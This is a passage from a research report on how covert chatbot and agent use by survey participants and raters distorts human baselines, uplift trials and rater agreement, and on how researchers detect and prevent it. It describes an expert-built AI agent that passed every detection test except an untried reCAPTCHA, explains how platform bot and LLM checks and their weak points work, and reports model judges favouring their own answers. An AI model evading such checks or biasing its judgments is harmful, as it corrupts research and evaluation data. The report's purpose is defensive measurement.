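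*c* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 12% of 1,000 responses, and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Then the contamination rate *c* is 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9%. Of the 120 flagged responses, about 75 are contaminated and 45 are clean. If the specificity is 90% instead, the estimate falls by about two-thirds, to 0.02 / 0.70, or about 3%, and roughly 97 of the 120 flags are false.

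Specificity matters so much because most responses are clean, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. With a specificity of 88%, false alarms alone would account for all 120 flags, and the estimated contamination would be zero. A researcher who doesn't know the detector's specificity can therefore learn very little about contamination from a flagged share of 12%.

The same correction applies to the seven-platform study. The table is based on the assumptions that the tests catch all the AI use in question and that honest people online fail them as often as the people tested in person.

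| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | about 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | about 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | about 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | about 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | about 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% | about 18% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | about 40% |

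The false-positive rate barely affects the estimates in the lower rows, but it strongly affects the one for Prolific. The 2.4% rate comes from five people out of 211, and the true rate could plausibly be 1% or 5%. The corrected share on Prolific would be about 5% if the true rate were 1%, and about 1% if it were 5%. The small Prolific sample adds further uncertainty.

Sensitivity is also uncertain, because it depends on the kind of AI use. The five tests caught every unaided commercial agent, but only two-thirds of the surveys in which a person helped the Atlas agent. Nobody has measured how often they catch participants who read a chatbot's answer and type it in their own words.

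### The dispute over agents

Much of the alarm about AI agents goes back to *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), which argued that they can pass the standard quality checks on surveys. Westwood acknowledged that there was no precise measure of the problem's scope. The paper won a prize from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), the journal that published it. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), he says that the technology to verify human participation already exists and that only the will to use it is missing.

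Rothschild and colleagues reply that what agents can do doesn't show how often people use them, which has to be measured on working platforms. They also object to a follow-up in which Westwood and Samuel Frederick reported contamination on one platform, based on typing speed and pasting. They say Westwood and Frederick did not publish the survey or their sampling and analysis procedures. They add that the two apparently took none of the usual steps to discourage AI use beforehand, so their rate is probably higher than a careful researcher would see.

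PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. Its two authors with ties to Prolific, Gordon and Rothschild, also worked on the ten-platform study, so that study's low agent counts are not independent support for their position. Prolific has used those counts commercially. Its chief executive cites them in *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) as grounds for calling the agent threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use.

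Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. The failure rate on Prolific was low, as Rothschild and colleagues would expect. Independent experts also built six agents without knowing which tests the agents would face, and the tests caught all six. But Westwood is right that an agent can escape detection. One expert, who had full knowledge of the survey and could practise on it, built an agent that no test caught, leaving aside reCAPTCHA, which the expert did not try to beat.

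The undetected agent took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would deploy it for the money. This is a good argument about cheap surveys in 2026, but only while the agent costs more to run than the survey pays. The argument is weaker for an expert evaluation task that pays $100, or for someone who wants to distort a result and doesn't care about the fee.

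A smaller dispute shows how easily a suspicion can be treated as a finding. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined reaction times from 39 Prolific participants in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and each reaction time tends to be similar to the previous one. Several participants' data lacked at least one of these patterns, and the researchers suspected bots.

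Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the original team's response, concedes that their markers could not establish the presence of bots but maintains that such studies are vulnerable. The team had compared suspicious participants with simulated data, but had not established how often ordinary people produce the same patterns. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing people in person.

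### Why the estimates can all be right

| Study | Platform and task | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, summarising abstracts | Summaries classified as AI-written | 33–46% of 46 summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, short survey | Participants flagged for pasting or admission | 83.7% of 49 participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, same survey | Participants flagged for pasting or admission | 8% of 50 participants |
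| Zhang and colleagues | MTurk, survey with AI tests | Respondents failing any of five tests | 41.0% of 100 respondents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific, same survey | Respondents failing any of five tests | 6.0% of 200 respondents |
| Gordon and colleagues | MTurk, survey | Respondents flagged as agents | 11–16% of respondents |
| Gordon and colleagues | Nine other platforms, same survey | Respondents flagged as agents | 1% or less on each |
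| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of study | Workers who ever had ChatGPT's help | 68.4% of 408 workers |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, all kinds of study | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1.00% of 712,930 submissions |

On MTurk alone, recent estimates of AI use range from 11% to 84%. The 11% covers only software that completes a survey, while the 84% includes anyone who pasted in written answers. The samples also differed, but we would expect a gap in this direction if many MTurk workers used chatbots by hand and fewer ran bots.

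The kind of task explains much of the gap between the 1% for all Prolific studies and the higher figures for particular ones. As a made-up example, suppose 5% of Prolific studies ask for a long written answer, and workers use AI on 20% of submissions to those studies but only 0.1% of submissions to the others. The overall share is then about 1.1%. Someone who runs only essay studies would receive AI-assisted work in 20% of submissions and could reasonably conclude that the average badly understates the problem.

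The 1% average is thus a poor guide for tasks like the 2023 summaries, and it is too low for platforms with weak identity checks. For a short multiple-choice baseline on Prolific, a rate in the low single digits is a sensible starting assumption, but evaluators should measure the rate again if their result depends on it.

### Raters hired by AI companies

No public study appears to estimate how often contract annotators and raters for AI companies secretly use AI. The figures above come almost entirely from academic research on open platforms.

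The nearest evidence is the survey of researchers by Velutharambath and colleagues, in which 44 of the 100 with crowdsourcing experience had noticed AI-generated responses. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. These figures count researchers who noticed AI-generated responses at least once, so they can't be converted into the share of responses that were AI-generated. Of the 44, 28 relied on a writing style that seemed AI-like and 28 on suspiciously fast completion, while only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Researchers who rely on style or speed will miss careful AI users and sometimes wrongly accuse fluent writers.

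The Prolific data may apply to some commercial rating work, because Prolific also markets its taskers to AI developers. Sehgal and colleagues counted evaluation and annotation among the subjective responses that ChatGPT helped with, but they did not report a separate rate for people rating AI outputs. They found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, which suggests it would be more common in expert rating, where a single item can take an hour. But contractors with a verified identity and a continuing job have more to lose, which could lower the rate.

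These unknowns matter more as rating work moves away from open platforms. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* describes a shift toward specialist companies that package human work for model training and evaluation. These companies can log what their contractors do during a task far more easily than academics can, but they also market the work as human, so they have little incentive to publish a rate of AI use that might embarrass them.

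## What hidden AI use does to evaluation results

A contaminated human baseline is a weighted average of two accuracies. Let *h* be the accuracy of unaided people, *m* the accuracy of AI-assisted answers and *c* the share of answers that are AI-assisted. Then:

measured score = (1 − *c*)*h* + *cm*

If people alone get 60% of questions right, AI-assisted answers are right 90% of the time, and 10% of answers are AI-assisted, the measured human baseline is 63%. A model that scores 62% is better than unaided people but would appear worse. The error is *c*(*m* − *h*), here 0.1 × (90 − 60) = 3 points.

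The error reverses when AI does worse than people, as it can on puzzles that people find easy. If *h* is 90%, *m* is 60% and the same 10% of answers are assisted, the baseline falls to 87%. A newer model that scores 88% would then appear to have passed human level, though it is still 2 points below the unassisted human score.

In both examples, participants use a different AI system from the one being tested. If they copy from the tested model itself, *m* equals that model's score, so the baseline falls between *h* and the model's score. This makes the gap look smaller than it is but can't change the order. The order changes only if *m* lies beyond the model's score and *c* exceeds the true gap divided by (*m* − *h*). In the first example, that threshold is 2/30, or about 7%. If the model were 10 points ahead of people, contamination would have to exceed a third.

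The formula assumes that the assisted answers would otherwise have been as good as everyone else's, which is doubtful because people tend to ask for help when they are stuck. If the answers they replaced would have been right only 40% of the time, the error in the first example would be 5 points instead of 3. *m* can also differ from the chatbot's own accuracy, since a participant may catch some of its mistakes or paste in only half the question.

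For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies. Their tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer. They then checked by hand whether each flagged person could have typed what they submitted. About 9% of participants had apparently used AI or some other outside help, despite measures to deter them.

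These participants outscored the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). That is enough to lift an average person above about 93% of the others. If 9% of a sample has that advantage, the sample's mean rises by about 0.14 standard deviations.

The high scores probably don't reflect greater diligence, because the same participants were less consistent than others on questionnaires. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, so some may have had another person do the work, which would look the same as chatbot use in the keystroke data.

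### A few heavy users in a small sample

Sehgal and colleagues found that a few people on Prolific account for most AI use, so how contaminated a small baseline is depends heavily on who happens to sign up.

If 5% of a subject pool would use a chatbot throughout a hard test, a random sample of 30 people has a 21% chance of including none of them and a 19% chance of including three or more. With the accuracies from the first example, three or more AI users would make the baseline at least 3 points too high, while a sample with none would have no error from AI use. In a sample of 1,000, the number of AI users would nearly always fall between 36 and 64, so the baseline would be about 1 to 2 points too high.

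A larger sample makes the error from hidden AI use more predictable but doesn't remove it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a 30-person baseline has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is more than one or two AI users would add to the average. With 1,000 people, the margin is under 1 point, smaller than the expected 1.5-point error from AI use, so the estimate is precise but inaccurate.

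Hidden AI use distorts some summary statistics more than others. One AI user among 30 people barely moves the median but may well set the top score. *TasteVal*'s baseline counts only the best attempt at each task. If each of two attempts had a 10% chance of being AI-assisted, 19% of pairs would include an assisted attempt, and that attempt would often be the one counted. The ARC Prize Foundation's current baseline, the median player, is much harder to distort.

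### Uplift trials

Hidden AI use in the control arm of an uplift trial usually makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 40% succeed with it, a true effect of 20 percentage points. If 30% of the control arm secretly uses the same AI and benefits just as much, that arm's success rate becomes 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%, or 26%, and the trial measures an effect of 14 points.

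In general, the measured effect is (1 − *c*) times the true one. Ratios can shrink even more. In this example, AI doubles the success rate, but the measured ratio would be 1.54.

Smaller effects take more participants to detect. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a contamination rate of *c* multiplies it by about 1/(1 − *c*)², as Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues show for medical trials in *Contamination* (2021). At 30% contamination, a trial needs 2.04 times as many participants. Torgerson gives a similar increase in *Contamination in trials* (2001), from 116 participants to 236.

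The AI example needs slightly more than double the participants, because a success rate of 26% also varies more from sample to sample than one of 20%. A clean trial needs about 79 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, and the contaminated one needs about 174. With only 79 per arm, the contaminated trial would have about a 47% chance of detecting the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which raises the required numbers per arm to about 134 and 294. In a test of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect means wrongly concluding that a model gives novices no significant help.

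These calculations assume that control participants who use AI get its full effect, but they may get less. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people in a control arm can turn to commercial AI tools "after hours", which is probably less useful than having access to the tested model all day. Hemming and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the share of contaminated participants by the fraction of the effect they receive. If 30% of the control arm gets half the benefit, *c* is effectively 15%, the measured effect is 17 points, and the required sample grows by about 38%.

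People in the AI arm who never use the AI also dilute the measured effect. If 20% of them ignore it, their arm's success rate drops to 36%. With the original 30% contamination in the control arm, the measured effect is then 10 points, half the true one, and the study needs about four times as many participants to detect it.

Trial methodologists disagree about how much a bigger sample helps. Hemming and colleagues argue that contamination biases the result in a known direction, so researchers can recruit more people and treat the measured effect as a lower bound. According to *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, uneven contamination can exaggerate an effect as well as shrink it, and recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem.

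In an AI trial, secret AI use could exaggerate the effect in this way only if it hurt the control arm, for example because a weak free chatbot gave novices bad laboratory advice. That is possible, but secret use seems more likely to shrink the measured effect. A larger trial can detect the 14-point effect, but it will still measure 14 points, not 20. Researchers can recover the true effect by dividing the result by (1 − *c*), but only if they know *c*. If they know only that *c* lies between 15% and 45%, the corrected effect could be anywhere from 16.5 to 25.5 points.

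Medicine gives a rough idea of *c*. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials of complex mental health treatments, found that typically about one in eight control participants received the treatment. At that rate, the effect shrinks by 12.5% and the required sample grows by 31%. A chatbot is easier to get than a course of therapy, so *c* may be higher in a trial that relies on participants' promises not to use one.

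In many psychology experiments, participants in both arms use AI, and the calculation is much the same. A chatbot's answer doesn't depend on whether the participant watched a happy film or a sad one, so assisted responses contribute no effect. Asher and colleagues estimated from simulations that undetected cheating at the level they found can cut effects by 10% and raise the required sample by up to 30%. The formula gives similar numbers. An effect 10% smaller needs 23% more people, and one 12% smaller needs 29% more.

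AI use can inflate results as well as shrink them. Sehgal and colleagues contrast Asher's simulation with one by Westwood and Frederick, who projected that an assistance rate of 4.4% would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. Under the baseline formula, that projection implies a gap of about 52 points between assisted and honest answers. A gap that large is plausible for some questions, but it isn't a safe assumption for all of them.

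### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Evaluators often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, which makes sense only if the raters make their mistakes independently. If two raters work independently and each picks the better of two AI answers 70% of the time, both are right on 49% of items and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. If both instead take every verdict from one chatbot that is also right 70% of the time, they agree on every item but are no more accurate.

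Partial use has a weaker effect. If each rater takes a random half of her verdicts from the chatbot, agreement rises to 68.5%. An evaluator who assumed the raters worked independently would infer that they were about 80% accurate. When each rater consults the chatbot on only 10% of items, agreement barely changes, from 58% to 58.4%, because the chatbot raises agreement only on items where both consult it. Raters probably ask for help on the same hard items, though, which would raise agreement more.

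Evaluators also waste money when raters use the same chatbot. A majority vote of three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time is right 78% of the time. If all three copy the chatbot's answers, the evaluator is paying three people for one judgment.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions affect annotators. They recruited 410 people on Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five annotators per excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but were no faster.

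The researchers then graded GPT-4's labels against the majority labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

The themes were subjective, so some of the suggestions may have been better than the labels people chose by themselves. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent set of correct labels to check this against, and an evaluator who sees only the assisted labels can't check it either. Their annotators also received suggestions openly and on every excerpt, so secret use by a few raters would have a much smaller effect.

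An expert who secretly takes the answer to an exam question from a chatbot creates the same problem. If a tested model gives the same answers as that chatbot, it gets full marks on those questions whether the answers are right or wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 64% if 10% of the answer key came from it. *Humanity's Last Exam* has some protection because its organisers rejected questions on which leading models' answers matched the proposed answers.

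### Chatbots that favour their own answers

When a rater asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, the chatbot becomes an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. If the chatbot runs on one of the models being tested, it may favour that model's answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written which. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

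Naming the models reduced the effect slightly, so it probably comes from style or content rather than a label. The effect was about half as large when the models judged simulated consultations with patients. The researchers have not finished a comparison with physicians' rankings, so nobody knows yet which judges agree most with doctors.

Strict marking criteria don't stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used pass-or-fail criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points, measured against a majority vote of five models rather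 than a panel of doctors. Combining judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that hidden AI use distorts results less when raters use different chatbots than when they all use the same one.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies exaggerated self-preference, the tendency of models to favor their own answers. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to judge answers to it, and so may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and judges often voted for that answer too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

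Whether a judge is biased or merely confused matters for contaminated ratings, because bias helps a particular company's model instead of just adding noise. Confusion can't fully explain the medical rankings. Random guessing pulls every answer towards the middle of the list, which could explain why the Qwen judges moved their own low-ranked answers up. But Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers about one position higher than the other judges did, even though the panel as a whole already ranked it first. Opus may make the same mistakes when judging as when answering, but that would still favour its answers.

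Hidden AI use has a modest effect on a human evaluation if few raters do it. Say two models are equally good and human raters split evenly between them. If 10% of the ratings come from a chatbot that runs on one of the models and picks that model 70% of the time, the model's win rate rises from 50% to 52%. That could change which of two closely matched models wins, but it wouldn't make a bad model beat a good one.

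### More uniform answers

AI use can also make what people write less varied. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed Prolific users, 34% of whom reported using an LLM on open-ended questions. It also compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with LLM-generated answers. The LLM answers were more alike and more positive, particularly when they described social groups.

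*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) also reports that the human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. If participants use AI to answer whether a chatbot's reply offended them, an evaluator could therefore get milder answers than the participants would have written themselves. However, the comparison used fully generated text, and participants most often said they used AI to help express their own thoughts. Such light use probably has a smaller effect on answers.

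Participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. An apparent difference of opinion between two groups could therefore come partly from how often each group asks a chatbot.

Answers written with AI can be more alike without being worse. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts. Summaries that a classifier labelled as AI-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, against 27.1% for the others. Some of that gap may come from the classifier, which could be more likely to flag generic human summaries. The flagged summaries also kept more of the abstracts' key terms (40.1% against 31.2%), a measure that had closely tracked human ratings of quality in earlier work.

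A researcher who only needs good summaries might be happy with AI-assisted ones. But using the same data as a baseline for human writing would make people look more thorough and less varied than they are. It would also make a model look more human than it is, because some of the "human" text came from a similar model.

### When 1% is harmless

The table applies the formulas to the examples above. The calculations assume that AI use is random across people and items, and that people in the control arm who use AI get its full benefit.

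| Share using AI (*c*) | Baseline (true value 60%) | Uplift (true value 20 points) | Sample needed | Agreement of two raters (58% if independent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.3% | 19.8 points | 1.02 times | 58.0% |
| 10% | 63% | 18 points | 1.23 times | 58.4% |
| 30% | 69% | 14 points | 2.04 times | 61.8% |

Sehgal and colleagues found a 1% rate of AI use across all Prolific studies. At that rate, none of these errors would change a sensible conclusion. AI use could shift an average percentage score by at most 1 point, even if it turned every wrong answer into a right one. Most human baselines have far larger errors from sampling alone.

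Even if only 1% of participants secretly use AI, the effect can matter when the true score is very low. If non-experts answer 1% of a very hard test correctly without AI and 90% with it, then hidden use by 1% of them raises the baseline to 1.9%, nearly double. An evaluator who wanted to show that non-experts can hardly answer such questions would underestimate how hard the questions are.

Hidden AI use can also matter when the result is very close, especially if someone is trying to change it. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that, according to Westwood's study, a few fake answers could affect a survey. If 758 people in a poll of 1,500 prefer one candidate and 742 prefer the other, 17 fake responses are enough to reverse the result, and they would make up only 1.1% of the data. A few fake responses can also reverse the order of two nearly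 tied models on a public leaderboard, where one developer has a reason to cheat.

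## Detecting and preventing AI use

The cheapest way to keep AI out of a study is to ask participants not to use it. Researchers can also make chatbots less convenient to use, look for signs of AI use in the data, or watch participants while they work. The more intrusive measures cost more. Any method that flags individuals will sometimes flag people who didn't use AI.

### Requests and obstacles

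Veselovsky and colleagues ran the main prevention experiment on Prolific in July 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. They paid 720 workers £10 an hour to summarise a medical abstract and randomly assigned them to nine conditions. Some workers received no request about AI, some an indirect request to use their own words, and some a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning about monitoring. Within each group, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some could not copy and paste. The researchers then used a classifier to estimate how many summaries came from an LLM.

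| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request plus either obstacle cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%, which people often round to half, but about one summary in six was still AI-written. Each condition had only about 80 workers, so the individual estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for AI use was 19% to 30% with a direct request alone and 21% to 35% with no measure. When the researchers pooled the conditions, the direct request and both obstacles had statistically significant effects, but the indirect request did not.

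The obstacles may work by removing the time that AI saves. Workers who admitted using AI finished 21.9% faster overall, but the researchers found no significant time saving among workers who faced an obstacle. The image obstacle is probably weaker now, because ChatGPT could not read images until about two months after the experiment. Images also make a study harder for blind participants who use screen readers.

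Summaries written under the direct request kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's key terms, which the researchers used as a proxy for quality. The drop was similar among summaries that the classifier judged human, so having fewer AI-written summaries doesn't fully explain it. The researchers suspect that the request made people reluctant to copy phrases from the abstract. A human baseline built from such summaries would make people look worse at the task than they are.

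Prolific's guide for researchers, *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, overstates this experiment's results in two places. It says explicit instructions reduced AI use from 10.9% to 7.1%, but those figures come from a narrower measure that counted only implausibly fast work and leftover text from ChatGPT's website. On that measure the indirect request did better than the direct one, at 4.4%, so the differences are probably mostly noise. The guide also says that combining images with blocked pasting nearly halved AI use, but the experiment never combined them. The near-halving came from adding a direct request to one obstacle.

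Xu and Malkin's results are also unclear. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, none of 50 were flagged, compared with four of 50 without the request. Blocking paste on MTurk led to many one-word or irrelevant answers.

Many researchers now combine several of these measures. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants had to pass a check that they had read the AI policy, and the group writing without AI could not paste text. The researchers removed 29 workers from one study and 35 from another, and acknowledge that outside AI use remained possible. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports that participants used ChatGPT less when a human assessed their work.

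Prolific's guide recommends asking about things only the participant knows, such as what they hoped to find the last time they opened a social media app. This suits opinion surveys but is no use for a human baseline, where people have to answer the same questions as the model.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI use by crowdworkers. Of these 44, 41 had expected it, and 31 of those 41 had taken precautions, most often warnings (21 researchers) and attention checks (19). Only ten had disabled copying and pasting. Five of the other ten who had expected AI use were unsure what precautions to take, which the paper's abstract makes sound like half of a larger group. The choice of precautions is more worrying, because a chatbot can pass most attention checks.

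### Keystrokes and pasted text

When a page blocks pasting, researchers lose one of their best clues to AI use. Rilla and colleagues recommend logging paste attempts even when they are blocked. They also suggest recording keystroke timing, backspace use, mouse movements and switches to other windows.

Some of these signals are much better than others. Xu and Malkin compared several with their own rules, which had flagged 46 of 199 participants based on pasting and admissions of AI use. Flagging people who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions agreed with these rules for 79.9% of participants, only slightly better than the 77% agreement from flagging nobody. The number of mouse clicks didn't help.

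Speed is also a doubtful sign of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes on the survey, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the prevention experiment, where participants summarised abstracts, AI users were faster. Summarising an abstract is slow work that a chatbot does in seconds, so using one saves more time there than on a short survey.

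A silly question, "What's the shape of a red ball?", worked better for Xu and Malkin. Among participants their rules had flagged, 41.3% answered with more than one word, compared with 5.9% of the rest. Most participants had not been flagged, so about a third of the longer answers came from that group. Two researchers also read the answers and judged which looked AI-generated. The rules had flagged 80% of the participants they suspected, but the researchers passed 11 people whom the rules had flagged, and it is not known which of those 11 used AI.

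Researchers can also ask participants whether they used AI. Xu and Malkin did so at the end of the survey and promised that the answer would not affect payment. All 150 Prolific participants denied using AI, including the few whose pasting looked suspicious. In the prevention experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers identified as AI users by the narrow measure admitted it. A denial is therefore very weak evidence that a participant did not use AI, although an admission is useful evidence that they did.

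Logging takes only a short script on the survey page, but it reduces participants' privacy. Xu and Malkin recorded everything that participants typed, along with their IP addresses, and told them so in the consent form. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only how text arrived, for example by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. Following that advice would make Xu and Malkin's rules harder to apply, because the rules depend on whether pasted text came from outside the survey.

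### Platform authenticity checks

Prolific offers researchers two automated checks. Its LLM check looks at more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting and switching tabs, for signs that a participant is using a chatbot to answer a free-text question. Its bot check looks for software completing the survey by itself. Both are free to researchers who use certain survey tools.

*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the LLM check had a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6% in Prolific's tests. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on how common AI use is. If 10 of 1,000 responses are AI-assisted, the check will wrongly flag about six of the other 990, so more than a third of its flags will be wrong even if it catches all ten. If 100 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted and the check catches them all, about 5% of its flags will be wrong.

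The LLM check also covers only free text, while about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other bounded answers. It therefore doesn't protect multiple-choice baselines or comparisons in which raters click on the better of two answers. It also doesn't suit tasks that require outside research, because switching tabs and pasting are part of the work.

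Gordon, who works for Prolific, tested the bot check against six other methods. In his test, 125 Prolific participants with very high approval ratings took the survey, and five AI agents each completed it 25 times.

| Method | Agents caught | People correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 71% |
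| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 69% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 85% |

The perfect score is less conclusive than it looks. With no false alarms among 125 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The 25 runs of each agent are also likely to resemble each other, so this is closer to a test on five agents than on 125. Visual illusions caught every agent but also flagged 29% of the people, so failing them is a poor reason to exclude anyone. Prolific itself advises against using the bot check when participants need accessibility tools.

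### Vetting people across studies

A single response gives a platform little evidence of whether a worker used AI, but the platform observes the same worker hundreds of times. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signals across studies, because a small group of workers accounts for most AI use.

Suppose a check catches half of all AI-assisted responses and wrongly flags 0.6% of the others. Over 1,000 responses, an honest worker would collect about six flags. A worker who used AI on 5% of them, roughly the rate among the heaviest users in Sehgal and colleagues' data, would collect about 31. These totals make the two workers easy to tell apart, although a single flag is very weak evidence about either. The calculation assumes that false flags occur at random. An honest worker who drafts every answer in a word processor would be flagged repeatedly and look worse than the AI user.

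Prolific says it scores participants' quality across its pool. Individual researchers can't easily do this because they see only their own studies, so many screen participants at the start of a survey instead.

The Pew Research Center report *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways to screen out people who answer surveys without trying to be truthful. The sample was 11,114 US adults who had signed up for online surveys. The first method used trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station (10% said yes). The second was Sentry, a commercial prescreening system from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national voter database.

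| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |

Mercer concludes that no single method reliably solves the problem. Voter matching made the data worse because about half of respondents declined to give their contact details, and most of those who declined were genuine. Prescreening improved the data about as much as trap questions did, but removed well over twice as many people. The prescreening may have been too strict, since about a third of the whole sample failed its written question, while only 12% gave a problematic written answer in the survey itself.

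Removing bad respondents can make a result less accurate. Before screening, respondents split evenly between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, close to Trump's narrow win in the 2024 election. Screening with any of the three methods gave Harris a lead of 3 to 7 points. Pew Research Center found that bogus respondents tended to claim they had voted for the winner, which had hidden a bias towards Harris among genuine respondents.

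The fieldwork took place in November 2024. Only 1% of written answers looked AI-generated, although subtler ones could have gone undetected. The study is good evidence about careless and dishonest respondents, but it can't show how well the methods remove AI users.

### Supervised and recorded sessions

An evaluator who needs to be confident that people worked unaided can supervise them in person or on video. The evidence that this helps is indirect. In the seven-platform study of AI agents, people tested in person failed the AI tests less often than people tested online, but the two groups came from different populations. In Xu and Malkin's in-person pilot with 88 students, nobody switched to other websites, which online participants often do.

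Supervision also has the clearest drawbacks. Someone has to be present or review the recording, participants have to keep appointments, and the sample usually shrinks. One researcher surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group of annotators with regular spot checks. Screen recording is easier to justify for expert baselines that take hours per task, because each session is already expensive.

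### Scoring raters without an answer key

Keystroke logs are little help when a rater only clicks "A" or "B", and evaluators often lack correct answers to check the clicks against. Peer prediction methods instead score raters by how their answers relate to each other's.

Simple agreement is a bad score because raters can agree without reading anything. If only 5% of messages are toxic, two raters who always click "not toxic" will agree every time. An older method called correlated agreement fixes this by subtracting how often two raters' answers match on different questions. These two raters match as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero.

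Correlated agreement fails if raters use the same chatbot, because their answers then match more often on the same question than on different ones. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the evaluator also put the questions to a chatbot, group them by its answers, and apply correlated agreement only within each group. Raters then get credit for agreement beyond what the chatbot's answers explain.

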